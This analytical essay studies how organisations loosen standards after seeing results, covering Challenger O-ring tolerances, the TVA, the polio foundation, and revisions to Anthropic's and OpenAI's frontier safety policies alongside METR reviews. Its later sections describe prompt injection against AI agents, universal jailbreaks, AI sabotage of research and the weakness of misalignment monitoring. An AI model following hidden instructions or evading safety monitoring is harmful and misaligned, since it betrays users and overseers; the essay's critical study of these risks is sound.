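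Problems with the design appeared before the first flight. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, loosening its grip on the rings, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered. In 1980 NASA classed the joint as having a backup seal although, according to the same document, nobody knew whether the second ring would work once the joint had opened.

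The flights then went as follows:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left the damage out of the next flight's top-level review |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not seal | Stopped classing it as a reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded first rings in two joints | Calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and accepted some erosion |
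| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed several first rings and heat had reached a second | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it before each flight |

The decisive change came in early 1984. Thiokol reasoned that hot gas reached the rings in narrow jets through holes in the putty, and calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still held. NASA and Thiokol then accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion in a design that had allowed none. They set this tolerance after finding the damage, so it was retroactive ratification, though the commission did not use the term.

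The nozzle ring of April 1985 eroded almost twice as much as the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only if the first ring sealed, which this one never did. He and his colleagues blamed the leak check, a test in which technicians blew air into the joint before launch. They believed that at 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the pressure to 200. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to Mulloy that a failed analysis of one joint should have made him doubt the analysis of the others.

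NASA and Thiokol also understood that raising the test pressure could damage the seals. The air blew holes in the putty, which let gas through to burn them. The commission found only one damaged joint between segments in the first nine flights, when the pressure was 50 or 100 pounds. After Marshall officially raised it to 200 for those joints, more than half the flights had such damage. Managers accepted this because they wanted proof that each ring was in place.

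In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company that if the nozzle failure happened again in a joint between segments, it could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but its members complained of delays and obstruction. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close its file on the problem while the redesign continued. When the commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called a clerical error. Challenger launched five days later, with the joints at an estimated 31 degrees Fahrenheit. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

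The night before the launch, managers had looked for an effect of temperature by comparing only the flights with damaged rings. The temperatures of those flights ranged from 53 to 75 degrees, with no obvious pattern. The effect shows up when the flights without damage are included. If we count only damage to the joints between segments, all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 or above. The managers had made much the same mistake as benchmark auditors who look only at failures.

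### A safety factor of three

Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the commission, objected to the reasoning behind the tolerance. NASA officials had noted that the erosion on the January 1985 flight reached one third of the ring's radius, and that a ring in an experiment failed only when cut a full radius deep. They concluded they had "a safety factor of three".

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage, which leaves room for heavy lorries and hidden flaws. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman imagined ordinary traffic cracking one of its beams a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers expected no crack. The crack means they have misunderstood something,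 and they can't tell how deep the next one will go.

Engineers often design a spacecraft's heat shield to burn away during re-entry, and they know roughly how much material each descent removes. If a third of it burns away, they do have a safety factor of about three. The O-rings, by contrast, had lost material for reasons that nobody fully understood, in amounts that varied from joint to joint. Thiokol estimated the maximum loss by fitting a curve to scattered measurements, some twice as high as the curve and some half as high.

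The margin also depended on which numbers were compared. Mulloy told the commission that the rings could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst loss in a joint between segments was 0.053, a factor of about 2.4. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the reviews had earlier compared a tested depth of 0.095 inches with a predicted worst case of 0.090, a factor of less than 1.06. By July 1985, a newer model had lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, and the top-level review that month discussed the nozzle ring without mentioning that it had lost far more.

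Feynman found a purer example of redefinition in the Shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and certifies an engine for a given time only if two samples have run twice as long without a crack. NASA began with a similar rule. When blades in a fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

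NASA then argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure. Feynman remarked that no engine had ever failed by that definition. He conceded that NASA might be right, since a crack that grows slowly enough for inspectors to find it in time is just a maintenance problem. But he asked how well anyone knew that cracks always grew that slowly. Three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades without losing one, which was encouraging but far less evidence than the original rule required.

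### Vaughan's case that people followed the rules

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol took growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes what she called the normalisation of deviance. Insiders come to see a breach of their original standard as normal, because each decision to accept it becomes the starting point for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her reply to Feynman: "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". By her account, engineering analysis and safe returns had convinced both managers and engineers that they could fly.

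Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't alarm engineers. Some were mixed, because an undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, and engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances that looked unlikely to recur. After enough flights, the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted. The Shuttle was in effect an experimental vehicle with faults in many parts on every mission, so one more fault did not stand out.

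Vaughan adds two causes beyond the engineers' own reasoning. The first is that NASA depended on Congress for its budget, and meeting the schedule helped to secure it. NASA halted flights for dangers it thought clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous fault that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. She calls the second cause structural secrecy, meaning that the layers of an organisation hide a problem even when nobody is concealing it. Senior reviewers relied on the booster team's analysis. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing on the seals had shrunk to one page by the time it reached the top, and the warning about cold was gone. The review process could have reversed the pattern, but in her words it "ratified it".

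So the people with authority to refuse had approved the damage without knowing the material facts, which would be a defective ratification in the law of agency. Vaughan argues that following the procedures gave everyone confidence. Staff who had filed the reports, held the reviews and obtained the waivers believed they had done all they could for safety, much as one would expect from Merton's theory.

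The best evidence for Vaughan's account is that the pattern returned with different people. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, after years in which insulating foam had struck shuttles that then landed safely. The investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. Their finding isn't fully independent support, because Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff and the investigators used her research on Challenger for the comparison.

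Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that she had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. The commission's record partly supports him. Marshall was supposed to report the 1985 bar on launching to the next level of management and didn't. It also failed to give the 1981 erosion a tracking number, although it gave other faults one. Not everyone came to regard erosion as normal, either. Ray had been objecting since 1977, and Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wanted to stop shipping motors. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, Thiokol's engineers warned the night before the launch that cold could disable the rings, but company executives and Marshall's managers rejected a delay.

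Vaughan explains the earlier flights better than the night before the launch. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that the accepted position had been to fly "without fear of failure", so the engineers had for a time shared the belief they later attacked. By January 1986 some of them no longer believed it, but their superiors could overrule them. The earlier decisions had also shifted the burden of proof. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. Under the original design, which allowed no erosion, the managers would have had to show that it was safe.

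### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The people who changed the aims of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had interests of their own and could lobby for a looser standard. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions rather than impose plans from Washington, a policy they called the grass-roots approach.

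Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) handed much of its agricultural programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers. The colleges knew the farmers and had their trust, but they were closest to the better-off landowners and to the Farm Bureau, the landowners' lobby. The colleges' allies also held senior posts inside the TVA, where they defended the colleges' view of the programme's purpose.

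Selznick called this cooptation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to head off a threat from them. He distinguished two forms. In formal cooptation, the outsiders get seats and responsibilities but little influence, as when an authority sets up a committee of residents to help carry out a plan it has already made. In informal cooptation, the kind the agricultural colleges got, outsiders have real influence, usually without public acknowledgement, because the organisation needs their support.

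According to Selznick, the TVA came to side with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. It also retreated from its early policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, which left more of the improved land to private owners. Banton and Sills summarise his conclusion as being that the TVA was deflected from some of its major goals. The publisher's description of a reissue of Selznick's book quotes a harsher verdict from Jonathan Simon, that the strategy would "fatally compromise" the TVA's ability to change the region's inequality.

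The TVA's leaders had a reasonable defence. Private power companies were fighting them in the courts and in Congress, and local support helped the electricity programme to survive. A leader who chooses to give up a secondary goal to save the main one is still in control. But the concessions grew as the colleges' influence extended to land policy and to relations with other agencies. The TVA could still legally end the arrangement, but doing so would have driven away the allies it had made the arrangement to win.

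*Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines Selznick's study, disputes that the change happened by gradual accommodation. It gives more weight to conflicts within the New Deal (President Roosevelt's reform programme) and to what it calls "ruthless domination". If that is right, the TVA's farm policy resulted less from delegation than from a fight that one side won. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because an overseer can limit how much it delegates but may be unable to defeat a stronger opponent.

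### A charity whose disease was beaten

Franklin Roosevelt, whose doctors had diagnosed him with polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. In April 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that the vaccine Jonas Salk had developed with the foundation's money worked. Polio became rare in the United States within a few years. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts how the foundation recruited thousands of volunteers and, after this success, had to decide what to do with them.

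David Sills studied the volunteers just before that happened, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He predicted that the foundation would survive, because its volunteers had already made it broader than a campaign against one disease. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. Sills writes in *Voluntary Associations* that by 1967 it was concentrating on birth defects and still doing well.

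The sociologist Peter Blau called such a change the succession of goals. It differs from goal displacement because the organisation has achieved its old goal before it adopts a new one. The foundation met its original specification, according to a test that outside researchers had run, and then publicly wrote a new one. It did not redefine polio to include birth defects or lower the number of prevented cases that would count as victory. Donors who cared only about polio could stop giving, so the people whose support the change needed still had an effective way to refuse it.

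A sceptic could answer that the foundation still chose its purpose to suit itself. Blau's explanation is that an organisation needs new goals to motivate its members and "to justify its existence". Neither need is a reason to think birth defects were the best use of the money. This is an objection to the choice, not to the foundation's right to make it.

The Townsend Organization had the same need but fared badly. It campaigned during the Depression for national pensions for the old. When prosperity returned and private pensions spread, it turned to providing recreation for the elderly, and sold goods to keep itself going. Its membership fell sharply. Sills classes it as unsuccessful but counts the Red Cross, which grew after adding public health work and a blood programme, as a success. Those labels seem to depend heavily on size and influence, but an organisation can grow by abandoning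 a worthwhile goal for a popular one.

### Goals found by acting

James March, an American theorist of organisations, argued in *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971) that people and organisations often don't know what they want, and that they develop better goals by doing things they can't yet justify. If an organisation acted only on its existing goals, it would never learn that it could have better ones. The usual theory of rational choice leaves this out because it takes goals as given and covers only how to achieve them. The discussion so far has made a similar assumption, by treating an organisation's behaviour as either serving or betraying an intent it already had.

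March proposed treating goals as hypotheses. A firm might try something its strategy doesn't support, see whether it values the result, and revise the strategy if it does. He also recommended relaxing the demand for consistency and treating memory as an enemy when it ties people to what they used to want. But he meant this playfulness to be temporary. Afterwards, the organisation should either adopt the new behaviour as part of a coherent plan or drop it.

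The psychologist Karl Weick argued more broadly that people act first and then select an interpretation that makes the action sensible. He summed this up in the question "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" He liked to cite Harold Garfinkel's research on jurors, who seemed to settle on a remedy first and then decide which facts would justify it. In this view, a stated goal is often a summary of what the organisation has already done.

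Both theories fit much of the earlier evidence. The EvalGen participant who couldn't know what to do about hashtags until seeing one in an output was finding a goal in March's sense. The polio volunteers had changed the foundation's character before its leaders changed its purpose. If March is right, an overseer who accepts an AI system's unexpected output may be learning what she wants, and a rule that only earlier intentions count would stop her.

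March's theory is mainly about how people should form goals, while Weick's is about how they actually form them. Even if Weick is right that people usually supply reasons afterwards, those reasons may not be good ones. Garfinkel's jurors may have reached fair verdicts, but nobody could tell that from the facts they had selected, because they had selected them to fit the verdicts.

### Discovery or rationalisation

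March's argument applies to what an organisation wants, but the dispute over the O-rings was about a fact. NASA wanted to bring its crews home in 1986 as much as it had in 1977, but it had changed what evidence it would accept that a flight was safe. An organisation can find out by acting that it would rather fight birth defects than close down, but deciding to tolerate 0.090 inches of erosion doesn't make rubber more resistant to heat. Similarly, the sales manager who accepts estimated figures can discover that she doesn't need exact ones, but accepting the estimates doesn't show her that they are accurate.

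When what an organisation wants has really changed, asking what it intended beforehand is of limited use, since March denies that it had a settled intent. A better test is whether the new goal restricts what the organisation does next. A discovered goal should sometimes require something inconvenient, such as rejecting a result the organisation already has, whereas the organisation will drop a rationalisation as soon as the next result fails to meet it.

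NASA's tolerance failed this test within about a year. If 0.090 inches had been a real limit, a ring that lost 0.171 inches should have stopped the flights until someone understood why. Marshall imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. Mulloy told the commission that the bar meant only that reviewers had to "address" new observations before each launch, that is, check that they fell within past experience. That check became easier to pass as past experience came to include worse damage.

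The test can also give a mixed result. The TVA's new farm policy was more than an excuse, because it restricted what the agency did and even led it to oppose other federal agencies. But the restriction mostly suited the colleges and the larger landowners, and the tenant farmers it hurt had little say. Calling the policy a discovery by the TVA would require evidence that its leaders would have kept it even after the colleges' support no longer mattered to them.

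The choice-blindness experiments suggest that asking people what they originally wanted is of limited use. Records are more useful, so March's advice to treat memory as an enemy is risky here. An organisation can try a new goal while keeping the old one in writing, and set a date for choosing between them. Otherwise the new goal may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### The comparison with AI

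In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was mainly concerned with agents that read web pages and emails and then act for the user. An attacker can hide instructions in a page or email, and the agent may follow them. Developers know this, but Rehberger argues that they let agents act with less and less supervision because they mistake the absence of a successful attack so far for security.

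The essay argues from examples and doesn't measure how often companies have relaxed their own limits. Some evidence on users comes from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that experienced users of its coding tool let it work without step-by-step approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. The first finding is what normalisation would predict. The second suggests that many users had moved from checking everything to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible response to experience.

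Unlike the gas that burned the Shuttle's O-rings, an attacker can study an AI agent and wait for a valuable target, so a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety against attacks. Ordinary mistakes are easier to measure in AI, because a widely used agent completes more tasks in an hour than the Shuttle made flights, and developers can estimate error rates that NASA could only guess at. But those estimates may no longer hold when the developer replaces the model, whereas NASA kept flying much the same joint.

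The word "deviance" also implies a standard to deviate from. NASA had a written design in which no gas reached the rings, so the commission could date each departure from it. Many companies that use AI agents never wrote down how much supervision an agent needs, so nobody can tell whether they have lowered their standard or are setting one for the first time. AI developers' published safety policies are more like NASA's written design, because they state limits in advance and outsiders can compare the versions.

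## Safety thresholds rewritten as models approached them

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published promise about how it will handle its most capable AI models. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will check whether a model has it. It also commits to specific safeguards once a model reaches a set level of that ability, called a capability threshold. Success means showing that a model is safe to release, either because it falls short of the threshold or because the safeguards are ready.

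The developer usually writes the safety policy, tests the model and judges the result, and it earns money if the model passes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a good example to study because the company keeps the old versions online and logs its changes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The chief executive and the officer also have the final say on most risk assessments, so the people who decide whether a model passes can also propose changes to what counts as passing.

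Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The division into looser and stricter changes below is not Anthropic's own.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months, not three; an ability to survive and replicate unaided no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
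| 2.2, May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider to guard against | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to hold back unsafe models | Regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | The harder-to-reach reading of the AI research threshold | None |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: a reworded threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
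| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | Public reports must show where Anthropic has cut material |

The term "retroactive ratification" fits where Anthropic changed a threshold or a safeguard after seeing what a model could do, though the company doesn't use the term itself. In some cases, however, the company's own work fell short of the old text.

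### A deadline missed by three days

The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. After a year, the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, under which a model should stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

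Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made teams run tests often when they should have been improving them, and that nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer. Both reasons are believable. The company had written these rules before it had much experience with such testing, and it published its lapses alongside the new text.

In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded the threshold for self-replication to a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but the higher standard would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic said it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it worked out what the danger was. Changing a placeholder is easier to justify, but readers in 2023 had no way to know which of the company's limits were placeholders.

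### The insiders left out

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. Until May 2025, ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect against skilled insiders other than "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It was the company's first model under ASL-3, which Anthropic applied because it could no longer rule out that the model needed those safeguards.

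Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets round the safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

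The argument about jailbreaks depends on theft by insiders being very unlikely, because a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not take it back. Such theft may be that unlikely, but the changelog gives no estimate.

The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic had published the previous version only six weeks earlier and none of its reasons for the change seem to depend on anything it learned in between. The most likely explanation is that the company checked its security before the release and found that it couldn't meet the old standard against skilled insiders, though it has not said so. In that case, the change was more like NASA's waivers for the booster seals than the repair of a badly worded test, although Anthropic did at least publish it before the release.

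### Sixteen people in place of a test

Developers often use a rule-out test to show that a model is below a threshold. They choose a task that any model with the dangerous ability could do, so a model that fails it can't have the ability. Passing proves much less, because a model may do the task well and still lack other skills the threshold requires. Once models pass all the rule-out tests, the tests are saturated and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

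In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 approached a threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still in force. A model crossed this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that identified the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

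*Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes the model's system card. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. In one, it made code run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold speedup meant to represent 40 hours of expert work. In another, it solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software tasks, just under the threshold of half. Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily on an internal survey", in which none of 16 staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of better tooling.

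That zero was a revised count. Eleven of the 16 had originally said that such a replacement was unlikely, three had said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. Each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or took a more pessimistic view on reflection.

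The follow-up may have been right about each of the five. But if Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers counted against a pass, it made the same mistake as an auditor who rechecks only a model's failures, because some of the eleven could have misread the question too. Mowshowitz suspects the call itself may have reminded people how much depended on their not saying yes.

He also objects to the question, which asked whether staff thought the replacement more than 50% likely. If all 16 had seen a 30% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, they would all have answered no. Ruling out the threshold requires a low probability, but the survey could only show that no one's estimate was above 50%. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had said no, about one in six of its staff could still have disagreed.

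METR (2026) made related criticisms of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little information about the level of risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, as did the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field.

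Anthropic's system card openly calls the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". The company had also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. This report included much of what Anthropic would have had to put in writing if the model had crossed the threshold. The doubtful judgment therefore made less practical difference than critics feared, though the report depended on a separate promise that Anthropic could have dropped more easily than a rule.

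### The end of the promise to hold back

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop. A footnote dating from version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general obligation to stop. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company no longer promises to follow alone.

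Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So it did not claim that a particular model had forced the change, and by its own account it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

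What remains is a set of commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained.
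- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, or when Anthropic can't tell how good the rival's safeguards are. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 added a reminder that it is free to do so, though it would be free to pause without any policy. The old text mattered because it required Anthropic to pause, except where the footnote applied because of a careless rival.

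*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, narrowly sides with the company. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment nobody will keep, and it values the new reports and published goals, though these still rely heavily on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument about honesty is sound, but it applies to any promise that has become hard to keep, and a promise to stop was always going to be hard to keep once it took effect.

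### What counts as doubling the pace

The February rewrite also raised the threshold for AI research. A model previously reached the threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could replace one entry-level researcher. In the version now in force, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", a description that roughly fits the one it dropped.

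The change can be reasonably defended. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case about misaligned goals only once a model crossed AI R&D-4. The new policy requires every risk report to assess that danger, so the old trigger is less necessary. But the new threshold also determines when the commitments to delay apply, and raising it makes them apply later.

Anthropic then reworded the part about acceleration twice in five months. In version 3.0, the threshold was compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for an effective increase of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would mean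 an increase of 81 times.

In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median respondent estimated that the model had doubled their productivity. If the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic's staff had arguably reported that the model crossed it before the new policy took effect. Such estimates are unreliable, and the phrase about two years of progress supports Anthropic's reading better than the productivity reading. The clarification was therefore probably a specification correction, but it also adopted the reading under which the model stayed below the threshold.

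The July revision dealt with a subtler case. Suppose AI progress has been running at 9 times a year and a chip shortage would cut it to 3 times, but AI tools keep it at 9. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a year instead of one, yet the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, reasoning that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady trend might stay steady. It now requires progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help.

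That purpose is coherent, and February's comparison with 2018–2024 was already a step towards measuring against history. But a model could be doing half the work of progress without crossing the threshold, and if more chips then became available, the pace would jump with little warning.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

Six months after Anthropic's footnote appeared, OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was rated medium or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.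 It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other policies.

OpenAI wrote the exception three months before it first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having reached its "High" threshold for biological risk. That timing makes the exception less suspect than one written after it was needed, and the requirement stays in place until OpenAI publicly invokes the exception. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite instead removed the requirement and listed the circumstances in which it would return. On paper, OpenAI's revision gave up less, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides for itself whether its conditions hold.

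### Timing and direction

Anthropic's general defence is that it wrote thresholds before anyone could measure them, and that it can't reduce the risk alone if its rivals don't act. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei defended the 2026 changes in October as necessary for flexibility. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, who had given the abandoned commitment to slow or stop as one reason to doubt the company.

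Critics think Anthropic changed its safety thresholds because its models had reached them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the Opus 4.6 decision "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to halt development for a time. The policy in force in February 2026 did not require a halt, since crossing AI R&D-4 called for a written case and security that was already in place. Barnett's claim about the spirit of the original is better supported, because the 2023 policy promised that by the time Anthropic built models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before its first ASL-3 model, and in February 2026 it still described its account of the next level of biological danger as preliminary.

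The timing of the changes doesn't show which side is right. A developer that raises a threshold to let a model through will do so when the model gets close to it, but an honest developer will also find most of the ambiguities in the threshold's wording then, because that is when someone first needs to apply it. FIDE discovered what its fifty-move rule left out the same way.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If Anthropic were only clearing up ambiguities, some changes should have made it harder for a model to pass or for the company to comply. Every change to an existing threshold or safeguard whose direction is clear made it easier: those to the self-replication threshold, the rules on insiders and the promise to hold back, and both rewordings of the research threshold. The stricter changes mostly concern what Anthropic must publish and who reviews it. The main exceptions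 are the thresholds added in 2024 and 2025, but the February rewrite replaced the one for entry-level research.

The biological threshold may be another example. The 2025 text set it at the ability to "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. In a trial with Opus 4.6, people with the model did about twice as well as those without it, though experts judged none of their plans likely to succeed. The current text sets the threshold at the ability to stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Doubling a team's performance could well count as substantial uplift while falling far short of replacing such a specialist. But the current threshold covers teams with a few million dollars as well as states, so some models might cross it sooner.

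This pattern doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic may have deliberately set its early limits too low to be safe, in which case honest revision would mostly raise them. Each change also has a reason that a disinterested expert could accept. But readers can't tell from the reasons alone whether the relaxations were justified or just convenient, because Anthropic needed the relaxations and wrote all the reasons itself. It would help if Anthropic stated with each change whether its current models pass under both the old and new wording, as it did with the scores on the airline test.

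### METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, are a check by people who did not write the rule. According to the blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which made its earlier assessment look too favourable. So the reports sometimes contain findings that hurt the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, though a model's opinion of the case for its own safety can hardly count as independent.

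On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

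Jurkovic and colleagues agree with the conclusion but not with most of the argument for it, much as METR did with the February report. Their agreement won't last, since it rests on limited ability, the one reason for safety that each new model weakens. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

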